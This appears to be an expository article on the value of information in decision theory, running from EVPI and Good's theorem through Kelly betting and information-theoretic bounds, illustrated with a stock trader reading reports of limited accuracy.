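# When to stop gathering information and act: diminishing returns to knowledge, with a stock-market example

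## What a trader's knowledge is worth

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. The agent can often learn more before it chooses, but learning takes time and money. A stock trader, for example, could spend all year reading about a company's accounts, its competitors, its chief executive's career, and the weather where its factories stand, but she will make no profit if she never trades. To decide when to stop reading, she needs a way to estimate what a piece of information is worth before she has it.

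Suppose a trader is betting on whether a share will rise or fall, and at the start the chances are even. She gains $100 if she is right, loses $100 if she is wrong, and gains or loses nothing if she stays out. Before betting, she may read reports, each of which is right 60% of the time. The reports are independent given the share's true direction, so whether one is right doesn't change the chance that the next one is. The same arithmetic applies to a doctor who uses test results to choose between two treatments.

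### The price of a report and the price of the truth

With no reports, either bet has an expected result of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $100 = $0, where "expected" means the average of the possible results, weighted by probability. With one report, the trader bets in the direction it indicates and expects 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20. If she could learn the true direction before betting, she would win $100 every time.

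The value of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. Having no reports is therefore worth $0, having one report is worth $20, and knowing the truth is worth $100. A report's marginal value is what it adds to everything the trader already knows, so this report is worth $20 only because she reads it first.

The standard names for these quantities come from two Harvard professors, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. They called the worth of learning the truth before deciding the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. In symbols, with a for an act, s for the true state of the world, u(a, s) for the result of doing a when s is true, and E for the average over states:

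EVPI = E[ max over a of u(a, s) ] − max over a of E[ u(a, s) ]

To the left of the minus sign the agent learns the state and then picks the best act for it. To the right it must pick one act and take the average. For the trader the formula gives $100 − $0. A real report is imperfect, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is what a particular imperfect observation z should add to the decision. The formula is the same, except that the agent now picks the best act for each z it might see:

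EVSI = E over z of [ max over a of E[ u(a, s) given z ] ] − max over a of E[ u(a, s) ]

This is $20 for one report. The EVSI of real evidence can't exceed the EVPI, because evidence can at most reveal the truth.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also derived the EVPI from what they called opportunity loss, the shortfall between what an act brings and what the best act would have brought. Suppose the trader bets on a rise without reading anything. If the share rises, she loses nothing by her ignorance. If it falls, she ends up at −$100 when she could have had +$100, a shortfall of $200. The two outcomes are equally likely, so her expected shortfall is $100, which equals the EVPI. In general, the EVPI here is $200 times the chance that her bet is wrong. After one report that chance is 40%, so the EVPI is $80, and she should never pay more than that for further research, however good it is. The $20 she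 has gained from the report and the remaining $80 add up to the original $100, and the same accounting holds in every problem of this kind.

Opportunity loss is easy to confuse with opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative the agent gives up to do research. Suppose the report is free but takes an evening to read, and the trader could earn $15 in that time. The report then costs her $15. Subtracting this from the EVSI of $20 leaves $5, which Raiffa and Schlaifer called the net gain of sampling. If she could earn $25 that evening, she should not read the report.

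In his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard presented the value of perfect information as the fee one would pay a clairvoyant (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). That fee is the most that any real study of the same question could be worth. Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1 in some unit of money, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely. Without further knowledge, the company does best to bid 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning its own costs in advance would add about 0.01 to that profit, while learning the rivals' lowest bid would add another 0.28, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, yet learning the rival bid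 is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then decide whether to win the contract and can win it at the highest price possible. Howard concluded that the company should not hire cost accountants for this job unless they charge very little.

### Information that could not change the decision

Howard was partly objecting to the habit of applying Claude Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication systems, to other problems. That measure depends only on probabilities. If losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information, even though only the loss would be ruinous. In decision theory, the value of news depends on what it lets the agent do.

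Information that could not change the decision is therefore worth nothing, even when it is true and relevant. Suppose the trader instead starts out thinking a rise is 80% likely, so that betting on a rise has an expected result of $60. If she reads one report and it points to a rise, her probability of a rise goes up to about 86% and the bet is worth about $71. If it points to a fall, the probability drops to about 73% and the bet is worth about $45. Either way she still bets on a rise. The favourable report has a 56% chance of turning up and the unfavourable one 44%, so the average value of the bet is still $60. The report shifts her estimate by six or seven percentage points but is worth nothing to her. Knowing the outcome in advance would still be worth $40, because one time in five it would make her switch her bet.

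Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns against loosely defining the value of information as the change in expected value before and after learning. The unfavourable report lowers the trader's expected result from $60 to $45, but it doesn't cost her $15, because it only shows her that her prospects were worse than she had believed. The right comparison, which Raiffa and Schlaifer built into their definitions, uses the new probabilities on both sides. It subtracts the value of the act she had planned, given the news, from the value of the best act, given the same news. Here the two acts are the same, so the value of the report is zero.

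Lecturers use the stock market to make the same point. In an example from *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, an investor's best plan without advice is to buy a high-risk stock. An expert's forecast of a rising market does not change that plan.

A graph shows when a report has value. The horizontal axis is the probability of a rise, and the vertical axis is the expected result of the best bet. The line is a V that falls from $100 at 0% to $0 at 50%, then rises to $100 at 100%. Reading a report moves the trader to one of two probabilities, and their average, weighted by how likely each is, equals the probability she started from. From 50% she goes to 40% or 60%, which are on different arms of the V, and her expected result rises from $0 to $20 either way. From 80% she goes to 73% or 86%. Both are on the same straight arm, so her expected result is, on average,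 the same as before. For this trader, a report has value only if one possible result would put her below 50% and the other above it.

### Why free information never lowers the expected result

An agent is never better off refusing free information if it maximises expected utility (the average of how much it wants each possible result, weighted by probability) and has no other agents to deal with. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in a three-page note in 1967. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a gambler who has two probabilities that a horse will win, one based on the jockey alone and the other on the jockey and much else. Each is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why the gambler should prefer the second.

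We can check the argument on the running example. Each figure in the table below is the chance of seeing that report multiplied by the expected result of that bet once she has seen it.

| | Bet on a rise | Bet on a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Report points to a rise (50%) | +$10 | −$10 |
| Report points to a fall (50%) | −$10 | +$10 |
| Column total | $0 | $0 |

A trader who ignores the report has to choose a whole column, and gets $0. A trader who reads it may choose the better figure in each row, and gets $10 + $10 = $20. She could still choose the same column in both rows if she wanted to, so reading can never leave her with less than ignoring. In general, if g(k, j) is the figure for result k and act j, then

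sum over k of [ max over j of g(k, j) ] ≥ max over j of [ sum over k of g(k, j) ]

and that is the whole proof. The two sides are equal when some single act is best whatever the result, which is the case of the trader who was already 80% sure. The theorem concerns expected results only. A trader who would have guessed right may read a wrong report, follow it and lose $100, and reading it was still the better policy.

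Others had this idea before Good. The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces it to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. In Ramsey's version, the agent can adjust its action by small degrees, so the V becomes a smooth curve with no straight stretches and every relevant fact is worth at least a little. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected forerunner, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931. Leonard Savage proved a version of the theorem in 1954, and Good acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer.

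Skyrms sets out several of the theorem's assumptions. One is that looking does not change what the agent looks at or the acts available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when asked if he is sure it is dry, replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. The assumption also fails for a trader if the price moves while she reads. Another assumption is that the agent expects to revise its probabilities by the standard rule and then take the best act. Someone who knows that she panics at bad headlines may have good reason not to read them.

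Good's result also assumes a particular decision theory. Good worked within Savage's framework, where the agent weighs each possible state of the world by its probability and does not treat its own choice as evidence about which state is actual. Good's result fails under evidential decision theory, which some philosophers prefer and which does treat the choice as evidence. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and otherwise nothing. The agent may take the opaque box or both, and may first look inside the opaque box for free. An evidential reasoner declines to look because she expects that after looking she will take both boxes, whatever she sees, and taking both is evidence that the million is not there.

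*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim about informed decisions. The usual defence, which Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, is that the apparent exceptions hide a cost of learning, and that stating this cost turns the problem into an ordinary trade-off. That covers many cases, though it is a stretch to call the evidential reasoner's reluctance a cost. The example stipulates that the assumptions hold for the trader, including the assumption that no other trader changes a price because of what she has learned. Real markets often break that condition.

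Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of research from the result of the decision. This makes sense only if both are measured in the same unit and the agent cares equally about each additional unit over the range in question. The unit can be dollars, but it need not be money. The director of a clinic testing a new drug could count patients cured, both in the trial and as a result of the final choice. If a $100 loss would bankrupt a trader, she does not care equally about each dollar and would have to measure her results in utility instead.

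### When one source beats another

Good's argument compares having some information with having none, but a trader more often has to choose between two sources. The statistician David Blackwell gave the general result for that choice in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states in modern terms that every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with one signal as with another if and only if adding randomness to the first would reproduce the second.

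Suppose a rival service sells reports that are right 70% of the time, and someone reverses each forecast with a probability of one in four. The altered reports are right 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time, as often as the trader's own. A 60% report is therefore equivalent to a 70% report with noise added, so nobody should prefer it at the same price, whatever they have at stake. Having no report is equivalent to having one so noisy that it is right half the time, so Good's result is a special case.

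Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. Suppose one analyst warns before every fall but also before half of all rises, while a second never raises a false alarm but misses half the falls. On the trader's usual terms, each is worth $50. If a losing bet on a rise costs $300 instead of $100, the first is still worth $50, but the second is worth only $25, because without a warning the trader has no bet worth making and stays out. If the $300 loss applies to a losing bet on a fall instead, the first is worth $25 and the second $50. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possible states, as here, the whole comparison can be described by these two kinds of error, false alarms and missed falls. One source is more informative for everyone only when Blackwell's condition holds; otherwise, the better source depends on what the trader stands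 to lose.

### A finite body of knowledge

The number of true statements about a company has no obvious limit, but most have no bearing on whether the share will rise. For deciding when to stop, a finite body of knowledge is a limited stock of facts that do bear on the decision. For the trader, it is the set of reports that exist. Reading them all has a definite expected value, and once she has read the last one, more reading adds nothing to her profit. She may still want more knowledge for its own sake (its final value), but the value of information includes only how knowledge helps her get something else (its instrumental value).

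All the reports together can be worth at most $100, the EVPI. They may well be worth less, since reading every one could still leave the trader unsure which way the price will move. The limit depends on the stakes, not on how many reports exist, so a thousand reports can be worth at most ten cents each on average, and a million at most a hundredth of a cent. The average value per report must therefore eventually become small as the trader keeps reading, but the value need not fall steadily from one report to the next. A worthless report could come just before one worth several dollars.

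## Why each further fact usually adds less

The next report is usually worth less than the one before because new facts overlap with facts the agent already has, a sensible agent reads the most useful ones first, and each improvement in its decision leaves less room for another. The ceiling on the total value of a finite body of knowledge doesn't explain this decline.

### Overlap, order and remaining room

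Suppose a newspaper reprints the report that the trader has just read. The reprint is right 60% of the time, like the original, but it adds nothing because she can predict every word of it. The reports in the running example also overlap, though far less. If the first one points to a rise, a rise is now 60% likely, so the chance that the second also points to a rise is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, compared with 50% without the first report. She can therefore predict a small part of the second report's content before reading it.

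*Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019), a paper on games, shows that under certain assumptions, the most a player could gain from an extra signal falls once the player has another signal.

The order in which the trader reads reports matters when some are better than others. Suppose she has one report that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 60%. When they disagree she should follow the better one, so the pair is worth $40, the same as the better report alone. If she reads the better report first, it is worth $40 and the weaker one adds nothing. If she reads the weaker one first, it is worth $20 and the better one adds $20. The marginal value therefore falls only if she starts with the better source. To do that she has to know in advance which source is better, as Howard's company did when it compared learning its rivals' bid with learning its own costs.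 In the running example every report is equally good, so the order doesn't matter.

One report lowers the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) from $100 to $80. All later reports together can then add at most $80 in expected value, but one of them can still be worth more than the report before it.

### The trader's reports, one after another

With an odd number of equally good reports, the trader does best to bet with the majority. The table shows what this is worth.

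| Reports read | Chance that the bet is right | Value of the reports | Added since the row above | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | $20.0 | $20.0 | $80.0 |
| 3 | 64.8% | $29.6 | $9.6 | $70.4 |
| 5 | 68.3% | $36.5 | $6.9 | $63.5 |
| 7 | 71.0% | $42.0 | $5.5 | $58.0 |
| 9 | 73.3% | $46.7 | $4.6 | $53.3 |

With three reports, the majority is right if all three are right, which has a chance of 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are right, which has a chance of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 0.648, so the expected result is 0.648 × $100 − 0.352 × $100 = $29.60. The table leaves out even numbers of reports because a second report is worth nothing to this trader after the first. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also includes this odd result as an exercise.

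Calculating what two more reports add shows why the additions shrink. Two more reports change the trader's bet only if the earlier ones are split by a single vote and both new ones go against the majority. After one report, this happens 24% of the time. In 14.4% of cases the first report is wrong and the next two are right, so she gains $100 instead of losing it. In 9.6% of cases the first report is right and the next two are wrong, so she loses $100 instead of gaining it. The average net gain is (0.144 − 0.096) × $200 = $9.60, or $40 per changed bet.

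That $40 stays the same however many reports she has read, but the chance that the next two reports change her bet falls from 24% after one report to 17% after three, 14% after five and 12% after seven. The first 99 reports are worth about $95.60 in total. The next two have about one chance in 200 of changing her bet, and together they are worth 21 cents.

### How quickly the gap closes

Two economists found the general pattern for large samples. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, proved that after n reports the gap between the agent's expected result and the result of knowing the truth is approximately

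c × ρ^n / √n

Here c depends on the agent's stakes and starting beliefs, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the quality of the reports. With two possible states, ρ is the smallest value that a certain sum can take as t varies between 0 and 1. The sum has one term for each possible report, equal to the report's probability in one state raised to the power t, times its probability in the other state raised to the power 1 − t. ρ is 1 if every report is equally likely in both states, and it gets closer to 0 as the states become easier to tell apart.

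If a report is right with probability q, the total is smallest at t = ½, which gives ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)). For the trader's reports, which are right 60% of the time, ρ is 0.980. For reports that are right 70% of the time, it is 0.917. In a long series, each extra 60% report therefore closes about 2% of the remaining gap, and each extra 70% report closes about 8%. The gap shrinks exponentially because an agent with many reports goes wrong only when an unusually large share of them mislead her, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of reports.

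The formula implies that better reports eventually have a lower marginal value than worse ones. A trader with 70% reports starts far ahead, since her first is worth $40. Her tenth and eleventh together add $4.12, still slightly more than the $4.01 that a trader with 60% reports gets from hers. But her twelfth and thirteenth add only $3.17, against $3.53 for the weaker reports, because she has less left to learn. Moscarini and Smith conclude that when reports are cheap, an agent buys fewer of them if they are better. They also show that the number bought grows only logarithmically as the price falls. For the trader with 60% reports, cutting an already low price to a tenth would justify buying roughly a hundred more, whether the cut is from ten cents to one or from one cent to a tenth of a cent.

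These results hold for any finite number of states and acts. When there are more than two states, the two that are hardest to tell apart determine how quickly the value of further reports falls, whatever the agent believes or has at stake. The results assume that the reports are independent given the true state, that no single report can settle the question, and that the agent decides how many to buy before reading any.

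Moscarini and Smith's theorem that each single report is eventually worth less than the last also requires a technical condition, which the running example breaks. Each of the trader's reports either multiplies or divides the odds of a rise by 1.5, so the odds can only take values a factor of 1.5 apart, which the condition rules out. The theorem would be false for her, since every even-numbered report is worth nothing. Taken in pairs, however, her reports do follow the pattern. Each pair is worth less than 96% of the pair before, and the ratio approaches 96%, which is 0.980 squared.

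### When the trader chooses the size of her bet

So far the trader has staked a fixed $100. Suppose instead that she trades every period, reinvests what she makes, and can stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds. Each period she gets a new report on the next move, which is right 60% of the time. John Kelly of Bell Labs studied this problem in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), using the example of a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers have them, though the wire sometimes garbles them.

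If the trader stakes everything each time, her expected wealth grows by 20% a period, but a single wrong report ruins her. After ten periods, she has a 0.6% chance of having any money left. Kelly therefore looked at the growth rate, the long-run rate at which wealth multiplies. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, it is multiplied by 1 + f when she is right and by 1 − f when she is wrong, and her growth rate in doublings per period is

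0.6 × log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 × log₂(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. She should therefore stake 20% of her wealth on each report, which gives a growth rate of 0.0290 and doubles her money about every 34 periods. If she stakes 40%, the growth rate is slightly below zero, so she slowly loses money even though the odds favour her. Kelly showed that a gambler who uses the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

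The figure of 0.0290 is also a quantity of information. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. At even chances it is 1 bit, and at 60% it is 0.9710 bits. One report reduces the trader's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.9710, so the mutual information between the report and the share's direction is 0.0290 bits. At even odds the best growth rate always equals the mutual information.

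Kelly proved this for any number of outcomes, using a horse race. Suppose horse i wins with probability p(i) and pays o(i) dollars for each dollar staked on it, and the gambler divides all her wealth among the horses, with a share b(i) on horse i. Her growth rate is

sum over i of p(i) × log₂( b(i) × o(i) )

The gambler's growth rate is highest when b(i) = p(i), whatever the odds, so she should bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. Her growth rate is then the average of log₂ o(i) minus her uncertainty about the winner. A tip changes the probabilities and so reduces her uncertainty, but it doesn't change the part that depends on the odds. Her growth rate therefore rises by exactly the mutual information between the tip and the winner. The even-odds trade is a race with two horses that each pay two for one. Staking 20% on a rise and keeping 80% in cash is equivalent to betting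 60% on a rise and 40% on a fall.

Kelly's result requires that the gambler can reinvest his winnings and choose the size of each bet, that the races are independent, and that the bookmaker takes no cut. Kelly contrasts this gambler with one whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That man should maximise his expected gain on each bet, and so should the trader with the fixed $100 stake.

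A second report never changes which way the fixed-stake trader should bet, but it helps a reinvesting trader decide how much to stake. If both reports agree, which happens 52% of the time, the chance that they are right is 69%, and she should stake 38% of her wealth. If they disagree, she should stake nothing. The second report raises her growth rate by 0.0279, to 0.0569.

That is about 0.001 bits less than the 0.0290 from the first report. The difference is the overlap between the two reports, or how much each one helps to predict the other. For reports of this kind, each new report never adds more than the one before it. The information in the next report equals the uncertainty about its content given the earlier reports, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the trader also knew the share's true direction. Reading more reports can only reduce the first amount on average, while the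 second stays fixed because the reports are independent once the true direction is known. Three reports carry 0.084 bits, five carry 0.135 and nine carry 0.226. No number of reports can carry more than 1 bit, since there is only 1 bit of uncertainty about the share's direction.

### One bit can at most double an investor's wealth

In a real stock market, prices can move by any amount and several shares can rise together, so the mutual information is no longer the exact gain but an upper limit on it. Barron and Cover proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (1988) that side information raises an investor's best growth rate by at most its mutual information with the market. One extra bit per period can therefore add at most one doubling of the investor's money per period.

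They first ask what an investor loses by using the wrong probabilities. Suppose the market really follows the distribution F, but the investor believes G and holds the portfolio that would be best under G. Call the factor by which this portfolio multiplies her wealth S(G), and call the factor for the portfolio that is really best S(F). With f and g for the two probability densities, and E under F for an average that uses the true probabilities, her loss of growth is

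E under F of log₂( S(F)/S(G) ) = E under F of log₂( S(F)/S(G) × g/f ) + D(F, G)

The last term, D(F, G), is the relative entropy, the average of log₂(f/g) under F. It measures, in bits, how far G is from F. The equation holds because the g/f inside the logarithm cancels this term.

The term before D(F, G) is never positive. An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and multiplying by g/f turns an average under F into an average under G. So the term is at most the logarithm of the average of S(F)/S(G) under G. This average can't exceed 1. If it did, an investor who believed G could raise her growth rate under G by moving a little money into the portfolio that is best under F, so her own portfolio would not be the best one under G. The term is therefore zero or less, and the loss from wrong beliefs is at most D(F, G).

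To apply this to side information, let G be the investor's probabilities before she reads a report and F her probabilities afterwards. The extra growth she gets from reading it equals the growth she would have lost by keeping her old portfolio, and this loss is at most D(F, G). The average of D(F, G) over everything the report might contain is the mutual information between the report and the market.

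The proof allows prices to move in any way, but it assumes that the investor knows the true joint probabilities of the report and the market, that her trades don't affect prices, and that she can rebalance every period without cost. The growth rate describes her long-run wealth only if the periods are also independent and alike. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) gives a similar bound for information that arrives day by day.

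The gain can be much smaller than the limit. Barron and Cover describe a market with two assets. The first always keeps its value, and the second falls to either half or three-quarters of its price, with equal chances. Learning which fall will happen provides one bit of information, but it is worth nothing because nobody should hold the second asset in either case. Similarly, a trader who already knows that a share will fall, and can't bet against it, gains nothing by learning how far it will fall.

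Tepedelenlioglu (2021), in *Portfolio Growth Rate and Ergodic Capacity of Fading Channels*, derived a different limit that explains this case. An investor gains most from learning which asset will do best, since she could then put all her money in it. So no information can raise her growth rate by more than the uncertainty about which asset that will be. In Barron and Cover's example there is no such uncertainty, so the limit is zero. With two assets the limit is at most 1 bit, and with eight it is at most 3. An investor could collect bits about the exact size of price movements for ever, but their total value would never exceed this limit.

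### The best use of a limited number of bits

In *The Efficiency of Investment Information*, Erkip and Cover (1998) studied an adviser who knows something about the market but can send an investor only R bits per period. They proved that the largest increase such a message can produce in the growth rate of the investor's wealth is a concave function of R, so each extra bit adds no more than the one before it.

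Suppose the adviser has one good scheme that uses few bits and another that uses many. Using each scheme for half of the periods takes the average of their bit counts and brings the average of their gains. The best scheme for that number of bits must do at least as well as this mixture, so the curve of best gain against bits can't dip below a straight line between two of its points.

The theorem concerns the best message of each length, so it makes precise the advice to read the most useful facts first. It does not apply to an investor who comes across facts in an arbitrary order. It also assumes that the adviser and the investor both know the joint probabilities, and that the adviser can see the facts for many periods in advance. The adviser can then describe those facts together, which lets a message use a fraction of a bit per period.

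The slope of the curve at zero bits, called the initial efficiency, is the growth per bit that the investor gets from the first part of the message. By Barron and Cover's bound, it can't exceed 1. Erkip and Cover showed that it equals 1 whenever the adviser knows the market outcome and the investor would hold at least two assets without advice. The efficiency is lower if the adviser has only indirect evidence. In a horse race, it is the square of the maximal correlation, the highest possible correlation between a function of the evidence and a function of the outcome.

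Suppose the trader bets at even odds, and her adviser has seen one report that is right 60% of the time but hasn't seen the outcome. The correlation between report and outcome is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the initial efficiency is 0.2² = 0.04. Describing the whole report takes 1 bit per period and raises her growth rate by 0.0290. With the best possible coding, the first half bit adds 0.0176 and the second adds 0.0114.

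Erkip and Cover's simplest example has two assets, cash and a "hot stock" that goes up or down by fixed factors. Suppose the stock doubles or halves with equal chances, and the adviser knows which. Without a message, the investor does best to keep half her wealth in the stock. Her wealth is then multiplied by 1.5 or 0.75, a growth rate of 0.085. If a message changes her probability of a doubling to p, her best share in the stock is 3p − 1, if this is between 0 and 1. Her growth rate is then log₂ 3 − (1 − p) − H(p).

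Suppose the message is equally likely to raise or lower p by the same amount. Then p is still ½ on average, and only the last term of the formula changes. It falls from 1 bit to H(p), so in this range the growth rate rises by 1 − H(p), which is exactly the number of bits in the message. For example, a 60% report leads her to hold 80% or 20% of her wealth in the stock instead of 50%, and raises the growth rate by the full 0.0290 bits it contains.

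The range ends when the message is right two-thirds of the time, which takes 0.082 bits. At that point 3p − 1 reaches 1 or 0, so she puts everything in the stock or everything in cash. With a more reliable message she makes fewer mistakes, but she can't bet more without borrowing or betting against the stock. Half a bit raises her growth rate by 0.305 and a full bit by 0.415, so the second half adds only 0.110. Cover writes in *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory* that the gain equals the mutual information only in a horse race, but the hot stock also reaches this limit when the message carries no more than 0.082 bits.

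*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) extends the concavity result beyond investment to any agent who maximises expected utility. The quantity of information can be measured by the average reduction in uncertainty, as here, or by any of a wider family of measures. If the agent always gets the most useful information of a given quantity, its value is concave in the quantity, meaning that each equal increase is worth no more than the one before. If only two acts are worth considering, each increase is worth strictly less.

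For the trader with the fixed $100 stake, the best source that carries half a bit is right 89% of the time and is worth $78, which leaves only $22 for the other half bit. Real reports are less well designed. Her nine reports carry 0.226 bits and are worth $46.70, while the best source with the same number of bits would be worth about $54. The reports are worth less because sometimes nearly all nine agree and sometimes they split five to four, and a trader with a fixed stake gets more from a source that is equally reliable every time.

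Whitmeyer also considered the least useful information possible for a given quantity. When the agent has a finite number of acts, small quantities of such information are worth nothing from almost any starting belief, so its value can't be concave in its quantity. The choice of source can also matter a lot to the trader who starts out 80% sure of a rise. One 60% report carries about 0.019 bits and is worth nothing to her. A source that detects one fall in every 25, never gives a false alarm, and is otherwise silent carries about the same quantity of information, but it is worth $1.60 to her because each alarm makes her switch from a losing bet to a winning one.

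### Falling value without a ceiling

Diminishing returns don't require a ceiling. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, analyses an investor whose willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth, in a market where payoffs and signals follow normal distributions. The most she would pay for a signal is exactly its mutual information with the payoffs, multiplied by her risk tolerance in dollars. (The information is in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats.)

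Suppose the investor's risk tolerance is $1,000, and each report gives the share's future price plus an independent error that varies as much as the price itself. The first report is then worth $347, the second $203, the third $144 and the tenth $48. The value falls because each report partly repeats what the earlier ones revealed. The total still grows without limit, and equals $500 times the natural logarithm of one plus the number of reports. This is because the investor takes ever larger positions as she becomes surer of the price, and the model assumes that her trades don't move the market. The trader with a fixed stake can't increase her position, and the reinvesting trader can't stake more than she owns.

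An investor who estimates these values from past data may not see them fall. Estimates of mutual information from a limited sample are too high on average, because some series will match the payoffs by chance. Rice proves that adding irrelevant series always raises the expected estimate. In one simulation with 250 observations, five useful signals carried 0.436 nats of information about five assets, and the uncorrected estimate was 0.485. After Rice added 80 series of pure noise, the estimate rose to 1.494, although the true value had not changed. If the investor's risk tolerance were $1,000, she would think the noise was worth about $1,000. Rice gives an exact correction that depends only on the number of observations, assets and signals. With this correction, the estimate stayed between 0.433 and 0.440 however much noise the data contained.

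## When more information is worth more, not less

Returns to information tend to diminish, but they don't always. In the running example, once a trader has read the first report, the second alone is worth exactly $0, but the second and third together are worth $9.60.

### The worthless second report

Suppose the first report points to a rise, so the trader thinks a rise is 60% likely and expects to make $20 by betting on one. If the second report also points to a rise, which happens 52% of the time, the probability goes up to 69% and the bet is worth $38.46. If it points to a fall, the two reports cancel out and no bet is worth anything. Her expected profit is therefore 0.52 × $38.46 + 0.48 × $0 = $20, the same as before. The second report doesn't increase it because it can never make betting on a fall better than keeping her original bet.

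A third report matters only if the first two disagree. It then breaks the tie and is worth $20, just as the first report was. Ties happen 48% of the time, so the second and third reports together are worth 0.48 × $20 = $9.60.

The trader who starts out 80% sure of a rise needs even more reports before they are worth anything to her. Her odds are 4 to 1 on a rise, and each report pointing to a fall divides them by 1.5. After three such reports the odds are still 1.19 to 1, so she still bets on a rise. A fourth lowers them to 0.79 to 1, and she switches. Three reports are therefore worth nothing to her, and four are worth $1.09. Her returns then increase for a while. The fifth and sixth reports together add $1.69, the next two add $1.87 and the two after that add $1.88, before the additions start to shrink.

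Two sources are complements if each is worth more with the other, and substitutes if each is worth less. *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) relates the difference to the agent's current belief and the beliefs at which its best act changes. For the trader, that change happens at 50%. A source is a complement while none of its possible results would move her across 50%, as with a single report when she is 80% sure.

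### Why an adjustable stake helps

The second report is worthless to the trader with a fixed stake because she can't change how much she invests. The trader who reinvests can raise or cut her stake, so she benefits from the report whether or not it agrees with the first.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, worked out what a small piece of information is worth to agents in different positions. Suppose the news will shift the probability of a rise up or down by a small amount ε, with equal chances. They call the trader who is already 80% sure "confident", and the news is worth nothing to her. The trader with even chances and a fixed stake is "undecided". She can use the news to choose which way to bet, so it is worth $200 × ε, or $20 if ε is 0.1. The reinvesting trader is "flexible", because her best stake changes gradually with her belief.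 If she starts from even chances, the news raises her growth rate by about 2.9 × ε² doublings per period.

De Lara and Gossner illustrate this with a person deciding how much insurance to buy when every policy carries a fixed fee. If she thinks a loss is unlikely, she buys none, and slightly worse news would not change her mind. At one higher probability, she is indifferent between no insurance and a substantial policy, so a little news is worth a lot. Above that probability, a little news leads her to adjust her cover slightly, which brings a small benefit.

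All relevant news has some value to the flexible trader, but weak news has very little. With a report that is right 51% of the time, she should stake 2% of her wealth and will earn an average of 2% on that stake, so her wealth grows by an average of 0.04%. With a 60% report, she should stake 20% and will earn an average of 20% on it, so her wealth grows by an average of 4%. The 60% report gives her ten times the advantage over a coin toss and a hundred times the average gain. She therefore has increasing returns to the accuracy of a report, even though she has diminishing returns to the number of reports.

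### Why the first small amount can be worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a general version of this pattern in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). Under certain smoothness conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. If a larger amount is worth something, returns must increase somewhere in between.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and test its limits. Let θ be the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none, and let V(θ) be the agent's expected result when it makes the best use of that information. The original theorem requires finitely many possible states and signals, and the chance of each signal in each state must change smoothly as θ rises from zero. The agent must also have a best policy that changes continuously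 from what it would do with no information, so that a tiny amount of information never causes a jump to a very different act. Under these conditions, the slope of V at θ = 0 is zero.

To see why, write the expected result as

V(θ) = sum over s and y of p(s) × q(y given s, θ) × u(d(y, θ), s)

where p(s) is the starting probability of state s, q is the chance of seeing signal y in that state, and d is the agent's best act after seeing y. A small increase in θ from zero has two effects. One is that the agent changes its acts slightly. It was already taking the best act, which we can call a, and near a maximum a small change makes almost no difference. The other effect is that the chances of the signals change. Since the agent was taking the same act a after every signal, this contributes

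sum over s of p(s) × u(a, s) × [ sum over y of q′(y given s, 0) ]

where q′ is the rate at which the chance of a signal changes. In any given state the chances of all the signals must add up to 1, so if some go up, others go down by the same total. The bracket is therefore zero, and so is the slope. This sketch assumes that the agent's acts change smoothly. Chade and Schlee's full proof needs them only to change continuously.

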